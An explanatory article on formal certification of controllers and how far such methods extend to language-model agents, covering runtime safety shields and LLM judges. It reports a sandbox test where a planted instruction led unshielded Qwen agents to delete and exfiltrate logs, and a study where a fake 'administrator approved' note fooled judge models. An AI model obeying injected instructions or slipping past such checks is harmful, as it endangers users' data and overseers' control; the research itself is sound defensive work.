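An engineer can test a heated room by starting it at a hundred different temperatures and seeing where it settles. But if the specification covers every starting temperature between 5 and 25 °C, there are infinitely many starting states, so the tests may find a counterexample but cannot rule one out. A proof has to cover all of these states in a finite number of steps.

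The proof usually relies on a certificate, a mathematical object whose properties guarantee the desired behaviour and are easier to check than the behaviour itself. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that a system reaches its target, and a barrier certificate shows that a system stays out of a forbidden set. Reachability analysis, which computes where the system can go, can prove either property, though normally only for a limited time.

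### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V keeps falling along every run, the system must approach the target.

Take the room with K = 4 on a day when it is 0 °C outdoors, and suppose that each surplus unit of heat warms it at one degree an hour. Up to 20 °C, where the heater cuts out, the temperature changes at the rate

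T' = 4(20 − T) − T = −5(T − 16).

With V = (T − 16)²/2, the rate of change of V is V' = (T − 16)·T' = −5(T − 16)², which is negative at every temperature except 16 °C. Above 20 °C the heater is off and the room cools, so V falls there too. This proves that the room settles at 16 °C from any starting temperature. No such proof exists for the 20 °C on the dial, because a room at 20 °C does not stay there. The target must be an equilibrium, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that two earlier methods for neural controllers mishandled this condition, which made their convergence guarantees unsound.

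For a nonlinear system, the proof may hold only near the target. Suppose the state is a single number x, the target is 0, and

x' = −x + x³.

The first term pulls x towards 0 and the second pushes it away. With V = x²/2,

V' = x·x' = −x² + x⁴ = −x²(1 − x²).

This is negative whenever |x| is between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, x' is −0.375 and V' is −0.1875. If a run starts with |x| below 1, |x| can never reach 1, because V would have to rise on the way. V therefore keeps falling, and x converges to 0. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges to its target, so it contains every x with |x| below 1.

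A claim that convergence holds up to |x| = 1.5 would be false, because x = 1.2 is a counterexample. There, x³ is 1.728, so x' is +0.528 and V' is +0.634. The state moves away from 0 and reaches infinity in about 0.59 units of time. At x = 1, the state does not move. The region of attraction is therefore exactly |x| < 1, and the certificate covers all of it.

A failed certificate check often doesn't prove that the controller fails. If V rises at some state, this V fails as a certificate there, but another V might still succeed. In the example, the claim is false because the run starting at 1.2 escapes, and showing this requires x', not just V'.

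With more than one dimension, it also matters where V is guaranteed to decrease. Verification tools typically check a box of states, and a run could leave the box while V is still falling, after which the guarantee no longer applies. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) handle this for controllers that act in discrete steps in their tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. They choose a level ρ and a fraction κ. For every state in the box with V below ρ, the next state must also lie in the box, and its V must be smaller by at least the fraction κ. Every run that starts from one of these states then stays among them and converges. With κ = 0.1, V drops below one per cent of its starting value within 44 steps.

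### Barrier certificates and reachable sets

A barrier certificate is a function φ that defines the safe set by its sign, as before, and also meets a condition on its rate of change. The condition is that, at every state in the safe set,

φ' ≥ −αφ

for some positive number α. Deep inside the set φ may shrink quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease falls to zero at the edge, so the state cannot cross.

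For x' = −x + x³ and the safe set |x| ≤ 1, take φ = 1 − x². Then φ' = −2x·x' = 2x²(1 − x²), which is never negative on the set, so runs that start inside stay inside. The run that starts at x = 1 stays there forever, so it is safe but never reaches the target. A reach-avoid specification therefore needs a proof of arrival as well as a barrier.

Before choosing a controller, a designer can check whether at least one permitted action satisfies the condition at each state. If so, φ is a control barrier function. Suppose the room must stay at or above 12 °C when it is −10 °C outdoors, and the heater supplies at most 20 units. At 12 °C the room loses 22 units, so even at full power it cools by two degrees an hour. No controller can meet this specification, so the designer needs a bigger heater or a lower limit. Li and colleagues show that when the action enters the equations linearly, as heat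 does here, checking the extreme actions is enough.

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and computes the set of states the system can be in after each step. Suppose the x³ system moves in time steps of 0.1, so that the next state is x + 0.1(−x + x³), and starts between 0.4 and 0.6. A larger x always leads to a larger next x here, so it is enough to follow the two endpoints. After one step the set runs from 0.366 to 0.562, and after twenty steps every run is within 0.1 of the target, without having gone above 0.6. This proves a reach-avoid specification for the whole starting interval, for instance "enter |x| ≤ 0.1 within twenty steps without exceeding 0.9".

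Few systems allow such an easy calculation, and exact reachable sets are usually infeasible to compute when the loop contains a neural network. Tools instead compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain the exact one. A crude method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity by its range. With x between 0.4 and 0.6, −x lies between −0.6 and −0.4, and x³ between 0.064 and 0.216. Combining the ranges puts the next state between 0.346 and 0.582. This interval contains every possible next state, but it is wider than necessary because the calculation treats the three appearances of x as if they could vary independently. It is even wider than the starting interval, although the true one is narrower. These errors accumulate over many steps, and the computed set may eventually touch a forbidden region that the system never enters.

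### Training a controller on its own counterexamples

When the controller is a neural network, nobody can write down V by inspection. Researchers therefore train a second network alongside the controller to serve as V, and use counterexamples to correct both, a procedure called counterexample-guided synthesis.

An example with one adjustable number, k, shows how this works. The plant is x' = x³ + u and the controller is u = −kx, so k = 1 gives the system above. The objective is for x to converge to 0 from every starting point with |x| ≤ 1.5. V is still x²/2, so V' = −x²(k − x²). Training adjusts k until V' is negative at every state in the data. A search then looks for states where V' is positive and adds any it finds to the data.

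| Round | States in the data | k after training | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.8 | 1.0 | x = 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 | 1.5 | x = 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 | 2.0 | x = 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 | 2.3 | none |

The fourth search found no counterexample, but it could have missed one, so a separate proof is needed. For |x| ≤ 1.5, x² is at most 2.25, so k − x² is at least 0.05 and V' is negative everywhere except at 0.

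With networks, the steps are the same but training is harder to start. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, divide it into phases. They first train the controller to imitate the fixed-gain controller that is optimal for a linear approximation of the plant under a quadratic cost. They then train V for that controller, and finally train the two together. The training penalty at a state is zero if V falls by at least a chosen margin in the next step, and otherwise equals the shortfall. Every ten passes, the program takes random states, moves each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, and adds those that end in a violation to the training data. After 500 passes, it gives both networks to a verifier. If the verifier fails to certify them, it returns more counterexamples and the joint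 phase begins again.

The 2025 method of Li and colleagues replaces the imitation phase with a theorem of Zubov's, which describes the region of attraction exactly. It asks for a function W that is 0 at the target, rises to 1 at the edge of the region, and satisfies

W' = −Ψ(1 − W),

where Ψ is some function that is positive away from the target. For the x³ system, W = x² works, because W' = −2x²(1 − x²), and it reaches 1 exactly at |x| = 1. In the first stage of the method, the program trains a network to approximate W. It takes half its training states from inside the current estimate of the region and half from places where W is close to 1, and widens the training box to take in the paths of runs that converge. Random sampling would find few useful states, since the final region for a cart balancing a pole fills less than one per cent of its box. The second stage is the loop of searching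 and retraining.

Both stages were necessary. On the cart with a pole and on a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor, controllers from the first stage alone passed a test in which sampled runs had to converge, but a search found violations of the Lyapunov condition; both results held in every training run. Training on counterexamples without the first stage produced no controller that passed any test.

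### Checking infinitely many states

The last step is to show that an inequality holds at every point of a continuous region. The dominant tool for this is α,β-CROWN, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on a function over a box. If the bound is too low to prove the inequality, the tool splits the box into smaller ones and bounds the function on each, a method called branch-and-bound.

The x³ system is small enough to do by hand. To prove that V falls for x between 0.1 and 0.9, one must show that x² − x⁴ is positive there. Over the whole interval, x² is at least 0.01 and x⁴ at most 0.656, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.646, which settles nothing. Cutting the interval in half, and then again wherever the bound is still negative, ends with six pieces:

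| Piece | Least x² | Greatest x⁴ | Lower bound on x² − x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0081 | 0.0019 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.0900 | 0.0625 | 0.0275 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2500 | 0.2401 | 0.0099 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.4900 | 0.4096 | 0.0804 |
| 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.6400 | 0.5220 | 0.1180 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.7225 | 0.6561 | 0.0664 |

Every bound in the last column is positive, so six calculations have covered infinitely many states. The negative side follows by symmetry.

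The interval could not have started at 0, because the lower bound on a piece from 0 to a is −a⁴, which is negative however small a is. The same problem arises at every target, because the decrease in V shrinks to zero there, so verifiers usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. The proof then shows that runs starting in |x| ≤ 0.9 enter |x| ≤ 0.1 and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to 0.

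Interval arithmetic is too loose for large networks, so α,β-CROWN uses straight lines. Most of these networks consist of units that compute ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α from 0 to 1. The program starts at the output and substitutes these lines for the units, one layer at a time, until it has a linear bound in terms of the original state. The least value of a linear function over a box is easy to find.

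The advantage of bounding each unit with lines is that terms can cancel. The function ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|. For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts each part between 0 and 1, so it bounds the sum by 2. The upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1, which is the exact maximum. Lower bounds depend on the choice of α. For |x| − 0.5x + 0.1, setting α = 0 for both units gives a lower bound of −0.4, but changing α to 0.5 for the first unit raises the bound to 0.1, which proves that the function is positive. The program searches for good values of α automatically. The β in its name refers to how it uses the extra information from splitting the problem into cases where a unit is on or off.

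In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, a full verification run starts with a quick search for a counterexample. If the search finds none, the verifier computes bounds once for the whole box. If those bounds don't settle the question, it cuts the box into pieces, preferably along the dimension to which the bound is most sensitive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, when time runs out, "unknown".

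The main obstacle is the number of dimensions. Halving every side of a two-dimensional box produces 4 pieces, and halving them again produces 16. In twelve dimensions, the same two rounds produce 4,096 pieces and then nearly 17 million.

### Results by 2026

The 2025 paper by Li and colleagues shows how the evidence weakens as systems grow. The table includes dReal, an older general-purpose solver for formulas about real numbers.

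| System | Dimensions | What was established | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof of convergence to a small set | 3.9 s | 39,265 s |
| Inverted pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Same | 3.6 s | 1,480 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | Same | 76,443 s | No answer |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | Proof that runs cannot leave one set; search found no violation of convergence | 209,504 s | None given |
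| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Sampled runs converged | None | None |

The computation took four seconds in two dimensions and 21 hours in four. In six dimensions, it took two and a half days and proved only that the state stays within a certain set.

The paper claims regions of attraction between 5 and 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The 330-fold gain for the cart with a pole is for a region with a formal proof. The 150,000-fold gain is for the six-dimensional quadrotor, where a search found no violations but nobody has proved convergence, so it is not a gain in certified volume.

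For the twelve-dimensional quadrotor, over a million sampled runs all converged, yet longer searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. The samples are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A box a third as wide as the region in every direction fills only about two millionths of its volume, so a million independent random samples would have about a 15 per cent chance of missing it entirely. The violations may be faults in the certificate rather than the controller, but sampling cannot establish which.

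Ledesma Martin and Pauli compare kinds of function in two dimensions to find which makes the best certificate. Their favoured candidate, the PLNet, is V = ½|G(x) − G(0)|², where G is a network that scales the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. This guarantees that V is positive away from the target, so only its decrease needs to be verified. They compare it with ordinary networks, networks restricted to convex functions, and a plain quadratic formula. After certifying the training region, they check successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails. The table gives average certified areas over five training runs.

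| Candidate for V | Pendulum, at first | Pendulum, with rings | Path tracking, at first | Path tracking, with rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic formula | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network (ICNN-L1) | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |

The PLNet did best on the pendulum and needed only one round of verification each time, while the ordinary network averaged 5.4. But when steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic formula certified more than twice the PLNet's area once the rings were added, in about half the time. Another convex design (ICNN-L2) failed to certify the pendulum within the 15-minute limit in one of its five runs. The pendulum is also an easy test, because its motor can exert 6 newton-metres and gravity at most about 0.74, so the motor can lift it from any angle.

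The best comparison of verifiers is an annual contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how 13 tools performed on problems ranging from image recognition to control. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, finished close behind.

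One set of 80 problems concerned the Lyapunov condition for a six-dimensional quadrotor. The two leading tools solved all of them, proving the condition for 68 and finding counterexamples for 12. No other tool proved it for any. The time limits averaged 27 seconds a problem, compared with the two and a half days above, but each problem covered only a ring of states between two values of V. A small ReLU network also replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the verifier had no trigonometric functions to handle. On 12 further problems about safety certificates, for systems of two to six dimensions, three tools answered all of them correctly.

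Verifiers are programs and have bugs. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect answer and award 10 for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers marked incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual searches. A false proof goes unpenalised if no rival finds the counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in an image-recognition set, and α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. No tool refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the set contained few known counterexamples, and its proposers warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers.

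Rounding also complicates these proofs, which generally concern exact real numbers, whereas a computer running the network rounds at every step. The organisers accept a counterexample that violates the condition only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, but do not count it as refuting a rival's proof. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs and Vibecheck claimed 17 violations. These total 51, so the two tools gave opposite answers on at least one problem, and neither lost points.

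### Limits of certification

Faster computers will not remove every obstacle. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with no Polynomial Lyapunov Function*, study the system

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

Every run converges to the origin, as V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves, but no polynomial can serve as V for the whole plane. A run that starts at (k, k), with k above 1, later passes through (e^(k−1), 1), where V must be smaller than at the start. From (10, 10), for instance, x climbs to about 8,100 by the time y has fallen to 1. A polynomial's value at (k, k) grows no faster than some power of k. Its value at the second point grows at least in proportion to e^(k−1), because a V for the whole plane must increase without limit in every direction. For large k, the second value is therefore greater. The logarithm grows slowly enough to avoid this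 problem, and V falls from 104.6 to 19.0 between the two points when k = 10.

Many established methods search only among polynomials, so they would fail on this system no matter how high a degree they tried. Close to the target, however, the polynomial V = x² + y² works, because V' = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y² is negative inside the circle of radius 1.

Blondel, Bournez, Koiran and Tsitsiklis (2001) proved a broader result in *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*. At each step, their systems multiply the state by a fixed matrix and clip any coordinate that exceeds a limit to that limit. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether all runs converge to zero. A few ReLU units can do this clipping, so the result applies to some loops made of neural networks.

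When the plant is a ReLU network, a computer can in principle always determine whether a given ReLU network V decreases over one step on a given box, because each unit is either on or off and there are finitely many combinations. However, the check may take very long. One set of competition problems consists of 3-SAT logic puzzles translated into networks, and no known algorithm solves all such puzzles in a reasonable time. An engineer whose search for a certificate fails may therefore never learn whether the controller or the search is at fault.

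A proof that a controller meets its objective holds only for the equations it assumes. Suppose a disturbance w is added to the earlier example, so that x' = −x + x³ + w. For x between 0 and 1, the pull towards the target, x − x³, is never more than 0.385. If w is a steady 0.4, x' is positive at every x from 0 upwards, so a run that starts on the target drifts past 1 and grows without bound. The proof of convergence for |x| below 1 was valid, but it assumed w = 0.

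The usual remedy is to assume a bound on the disturbance and prove a weaker result. If |w| never exceeds 0.3, V falls whenever |x| is between 0.34 and 0.78, so runs that start within 0.78 of the target end up within 0.34 of it. In the tutorial, Li and colleagues give a general version for discrete steps. If V would fall by the fraction κ in each step without the disturbance, and the disturbance adds at most ν, then a state that starts in the region V ≤ ρ stays there as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the disturbance can add up to 0.1 to V in each step.

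Errors in the model have similar effects. If the true plant is x' = −x + 1.2x³, convergence holds only for |x| below about 0.91. At x = 0.95, which the original proof covers, the state moves away from the target. Such errors can affect the quadrotor problems in the competition, whose plant is a network trained to approximate the real dynamics, and the work of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, which replaces continuous motion with steps of 0.05 seconds. An engineer can treat the difference between model and plant as another disturbance, but has to bound it using measurements or physics. Both are available for a pendulum or a quadrotor, but nobody has equations of motion for the websites, files and people that a language-model agent acts on.

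## Can an agent built on a language model be verified in this way?

An agent built on a language model takes a request in ordinary words and works on it by calling tools. It might read a file, use the contents to choose the next call, and continue until it finishes or gives up. The agent and its surroundings form a closed loop, but the methods of the previous section run into four difficulties here. First, there are no equations of motion. Second, the controller is a network with billions of weights that its users replace every few months, and a proof about one network does not carry over to its successor. Third, the goal is a sentence rather than a set of states. Fourth, feedback can correct the temperature of a room that gets too cold, but it comes too late after an agent deletes a database or wires a payment, because the agent cannot undo these actions.

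Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid most of these difficulties by certifying a filter instead of the agent. They treat the language model as the controller and the software around it as the plant. Other papers divide the loop differently. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the controller is the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tool calls. In *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), the language model is the plant, and the controller chooses what text to put in front of it. That paper states that it has no guarantee as strong as a Lyapunov certificate, because the model's outputs are random. Because Baheri and Wei treat the opaque language model as the controller, a proof doesn't need to describe it, provided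 that the proof covers every controller the filter admits.

### From a transcript to a few facts

A language model's next call may depend on its whole transcript, which grows without limit. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, called predicates, that an engineer chooses for the application. In their file-system sandbox, the predicates record whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write there, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. These four predicates give at most 16 states.

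The actions are a finite list of tool-call types. One of them, HALT, hands control to a human and ends the run safely. The filter, which Baheri and Wei call a shield, lists the calls that may run in each state, always including HALT. If the language model proposes any other call, the software can either end the run or refuse the call and ask the model again.

The specification requires the probability that the agent reaches an unsafe state within T calls to be at most ε. Baheri and Wei call this a reach-avoid requirement, but it doesn't require the agent to reach a goal.

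### Bounding the risk from logs

Suppose first that the engineer knows the probability P(s′ | s, a) that call a in state s leads to state s′. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within k more calls that any controller could produce from s. With no calls left, V_0 is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. For a state in which the agent is still running,

V_k(s) = the maximum, over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V_{k−1}(s′).

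The maximum stands for the worst possible controller, so no controller can do more harm, whether it remembers the transcript perfectly or acts at random.

In practice the engineer has only logs of earlier runs. These are hard to use as samples because the agent chose its calls in response to what had already happened, so even the number of samples depends on their results. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n for each pair of state and call before anyone looks at the logs, and use exactly the first n outcomes. If a pair has fewer than n, they assume that the outcomes the engineer has listed as possible for that pair could have any probabilities.

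With probability at least 1 − δ, every true distribution then lies within a distance β of the logged frequencies, where the distance is the sum of the absolute differences and

β = √((2/n)·ln((2^m − 2)·R/δ)).

Here m is the number of outcomes on the pair's list, and R is the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome.

An example agent has three states: working, harmed and stopped. While working, it can send an email, delete a file or halt. The logs contain 10,000 emails and no deletions. Of the emails, 6,000 left the agent working, 3,990 ended the task safely and 10 leaked a confidential file. Any of the three states may follow an email or a deletion, so m = 3 and R = 2, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives β = 0.033.

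The first step of the recursion looks for the worst distribution within that distance. Moving an amount x of probability from one outcome to another changes two entries by x each, so at most β/2 = 0.0166 can move. The worst choice is to move it from a safe outcome to harm. The risk of sending one email is then

0.001 + 0.0166 = 0.0176.

The risk of halting is 0, and the risk of deleting is 1, because without data we have to assume the worst case, which is certain harm. If the shield permits deletion, V_1 is 1 and the certificate is useless. The engineer therefore forbids deletion, which lowers V_1 to 0.0176.

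With two calls left, "working" can still lead to a leak, so the worst distribution takes its extra probability from "stopped", and V_2 = 0.0176 + 0.6 × 0.0176, or about 0.028. V_10 is 0.044. The engineer can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence based on the logs, that any agent behind this shield has at most a 4.4 per cent probability of causing a leak within ten calls. Using the logged frequencies alone would give 0.25 per cent. Most of the difference comes from limited data, and four times as many logged emails would lower the bound to 2.3 per cent.

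The confidence sets do not depend on the shield, so the engineer may use the same logs to design it. Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting everything, then forbids one call in one state at a time until the bound is at most ε, giving priority to calls that the task rarely needs. Computing the risk over the whole run matters because standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on the overall probability of reaching a bad state, according to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026).

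### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tried the method on a grid of 49 cells with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. A shield built from 12,000 logged runs, with a budget of 10 per cent, had a certified risk of 7.2 per cent and a true worst-case risk of 0.9 per cent. They then built shields from 200 new datasets, 100 at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certified risk. However, the first shield was so cautious that it forbade 50.5 per cent of the available moves, compared with 25.5 per cent if the method could have used every logged sample.

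In the sandbox, the agent has to get confirmation and then make an authorised change in a production directory. The logs come from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never went near either of the two routes to harm. A shield that treated the logged frequencies as exact therefore gave those routes zero probability, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial controller then did harm in all 200 repetitions. Baheri and Wei's shield forbade 4.2 per cent of the pairs of state and call, and the adversary did no harm. Forbidding every pair with fewer than ten samples was also safe, but it ruled out 80.2 per cent of all pairs.

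Baheri and Wei then put the same shield, unadjusted, in front of language models. They used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, each at two settings of randomness. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, and each ran 150 times. In 39 of the 150 runs, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the three language models at their less random setting.

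| Controller | Unsafe runs, no shield | Unsafe runs, shield | Successful runs, no shield | Successful runs, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded runs was unsafe. For a single controller, 150 safe runs show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of harm is below 2 per cent. The middle-sized model did better with the shield because it tended to try to change permissions before asking for confirmation, and when the shield blocked the change, it went back and asked.

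These are small models in a sandbox with six tools, and the people who wrote the theorem also built the sandbox. If the theorem's assumptions hold there, zero is roughly what one should expect from any controller, so the result mainly checks that the software does what the proof describes. A harder test would use a plant that the engineer did not design.

### The assumptions behind the certificate

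The predicates must make the process Markov: once the predicates and the call are known, the rest of the transcript must not affect what happens next. In the email example, suppose the agent can leak the confidential file only after opening it, and no predicate records whether it has done so. The logging agent opened the file before 20 of its 10,000 emails and leaked it in 10 of them. A new agent that always opens the file first will leak it in about half of its first emails, although the certified limit for ten calls is 4.4 per cent. An engineer can fix this by adding the missing predicate, but must first realise that it is needed.

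Such a gap sometimes shows up in logs. Baheri and Wei test whether the distribution of outcomes depends on the state before last. When they removed the confirmation predicate from the sandbox, the test flagged 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data. With the full set of predicates, it flagged none. They warn that although the test can refute a set of predicates, passing it never certifies one.

They also prove that if the distributions for different histories differ by at most η, the bound rises by at most Tη/2. For a run of ten calls (T = 10), η = 0.01 could add 5 percentage points, which is the sandbox's entire budget. In the sandbox test, chance alone could produce an apparent η of 0.2, so the test is far too coarse to show that η is at most 0.01.

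The lists of possible outcomes matter just as much. If one email in 10,000 causes a leak, there is a 37 per cent chance that 10,000 logged emails contain no leak. An engineer relying on those logs might leave "harmed" off the list for sending an email, and the certified risk would then be zero for a run of any length. An agent might also delete the logs without making a delete call, by writing a script that a scheduled program runs at midnight.

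The sandbox result seems to depend more on these lists than on the frequencies. Its certificate was 0.00, but β/2 is at least 0.02 with 4,000 samples per pair. A single permitted call with harm on its list would therefore create a risk of at least 2 per cent. The shield presumably reached zero by blocking every listed route to harm.

The plant must also respond to a call in the same way regardless of the caller, so that one language model can replace another without a new certificate. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does not separate the agent from the plant. It learns a Markov chain from an agent's own runs and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In its household example, the stove goes from off to on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions. That figure depends on the agent's habits as well as the kitchen, so a new agent would need a new chain.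 In household tests, intervening by prompting the agent again cut unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of task completions.

Software can check whether an agent has permission to write, but a predicate such as "this email contains personal data" is harder to check, and an engineer who needs it has to rely on a fallible judge, usually another language model. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) added to such judges' input a short note that an administrator had approved the action. At a fixed threshold, 8 of 11 judges then missed violations more often, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Baheri and Wei's proof assumes that the predicates' values are correct.

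Ray also shows that logs from an unfiltered agent may not predict how it behaves once a filter starts refusing its calls. In 389 paired runs, one filter stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when the filter was on. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it covers controllers that react to a refusal in the worst possible way.

### Avoiding harm and completing the task

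A shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, but an agent behind it never does anything. The smallest Qwen model came close to this at its least random setting, where it opened every run with a forbidden call, never completed the task and always halted safely. Baheri and Wei's program is designed to leave a route to the goal open when it forbids calls, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will take that route.

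Ray proves that this limit applies to any filter that must decide before an irreversible call runs and must leave acceptable runs alone. Such a filter can enforce only safety policies, meaning those that a run can violate only by doing something wrong at a definite moment. An example is "Never send money after the user revokes access." The filter cannot enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation," because it cannot retract a completed payment, and blocking the payment would also block the runs in which the confirmation would have arrived. A user's request usually resembles the confirmation policy, because it asks for something to happen. The certificate therefore does not show whether the agent is pursuing the user's goal.

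### Language models that propose certificates

When a system does have equations of motion, a language model can help with the proof. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can find barrier certificates for 100 systems with one to eight dimensions. For 68 of them, the language model must also design the controller. A separate program, an SMT solver, must then prove that the certificate meets its conditions, so nobody has to trust the language model's answer.

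One of the examples is easy to check by hand. At each step, the state (x₁, x₂) moves to (−0.01x₂, 0.01x₁). Runs start with x₁ between 0.1 and 0.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.55, and they must never enter the region where x₁ is between 0.45 and 0.5 and x₂ between 0.6 and 1. The proposed certificate is

B = x₁² + x₂² − 0.5,

which has to be negative or zero at the start, positive in the forbidden region, and never increasing. Its greatest value at the start is 0.16 + 0.3025 − 0.5 = −0.0375, and its least value in the forbidden region is 0.2025 + 0.36 − 0.5 = 0.0625. Each step divides the distance from the origin by 100, so B cannot rise, and the proof is complete.

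Given a single prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 of the 100 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 17. Taheri and colleagues then built a system that retrieves a similar solved problem, tests each proposal on 5,000 sampled states before passing it to the solver, and returns any violations to the language model for another attempt. With this system, Claude solved 90 problems and ChatGPT-4o solved 46. Claude solved 49 with retrieval and a first try, so most of its gain came from the repeated attempts. The ten problems it did not solve involved combinations of trigonometric and exponential terms, and the solver ran out of time on some of them.

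A language model can also work inside a control loop while a conventional controller keeps its guarantees. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes an overall trend of "rising intelligence alongside falling guarantees". It finds the best compromise in designs where the language model only adjusts the settings of an already certified controller, within explicit limits. The guarantees are weakest where the language model directly commands physical actions.

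### The case for control theory in alignment

Perrier wants control theory to play a much larger part in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He argues that most alignment research consists of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and that researchers have no common account of how safeguards affect one another. He proposes a stack of ten layers, from the physical hardware through training and outputs to social institutions, each with its own states, measurements and controls. Engineers would prove what they could about each layer and pass the result to the layer above as a description of its plant.

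Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, make a similar case from cybernetics. They treat the agent's accumulated text as the state, the language model as the regulator and the results of its tool calls as feedback, and derive six design principles from classical results. For example, an agent that ignores a failed test and repeats its old plan has in effect opened the loop, so the harness should require a diagnosis before it accepts another edit. In long runs the original request gets lost among intermediate results, which they call goal drift. They recommend restating the request every 20 to 50 steps, and revising the goal or asking a human if the same requirements keep failing. This nesting of a fast loop inside a slow one comes from Ashby's idea of ultrastability. For destructive commands they require a trial run and human approval, however confident the agent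 is.

Another principle, based on the law of requisite variety, requires an agent to have at least as many distinguishable responses and internal states as its environment has states. This is too strong, because the law limits a regulator only when different disturbances would lead to different outcomes, and an agent that books a flight can ignore almost everything on the web. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe their recommendations as falsifiable but report no experiments that test them.

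Critics of this approach say that language models have too many dimensions and behave too irregularly for control theory. Perrier replies that stochastic and robust control exist for uncertain systems, that approximate models can still give useful bounds, and that practical controllers often plan only a few steps ahead to save computation. His own example does little to support this reply. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, to recover all of a model's weights from one score. Suppose there are two weights and the score depends only on the first. Training noise keeps shifting both, so uncertainty about the second grows at every step, and the steady-state filter in his solution does not exist. The same happens with any larger number of weights, except in special cases where the noise lies along a single line. Baheri and Wei offer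 a better reply because they leave the weights out and prove a narrow result about a few predicates.

A separate difficulty is the lack of a model of the plant. Perrier answers that control theory can bound uncertainty even without a perfect model. That is true if someone can state a range that contains the real plant, as Baheri and Wei do with logs and lists of outcomes for a fixed set of calls. Wang, Yang and colleagues answer the objections that larger models make theory unnecessary, that cybernetics is too abstract, and that it adds nothing new, but they do not directly address the lack of a model. They do propose as a principle that an agent should treat its beliefs about its surroundings as hypotheses and test them with harmless commands before doing anything consequential. Such tests would reveal a missing file or an outdated manual, but not how often a payment goes to the wrong account,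 since that can only be observed by making payments.

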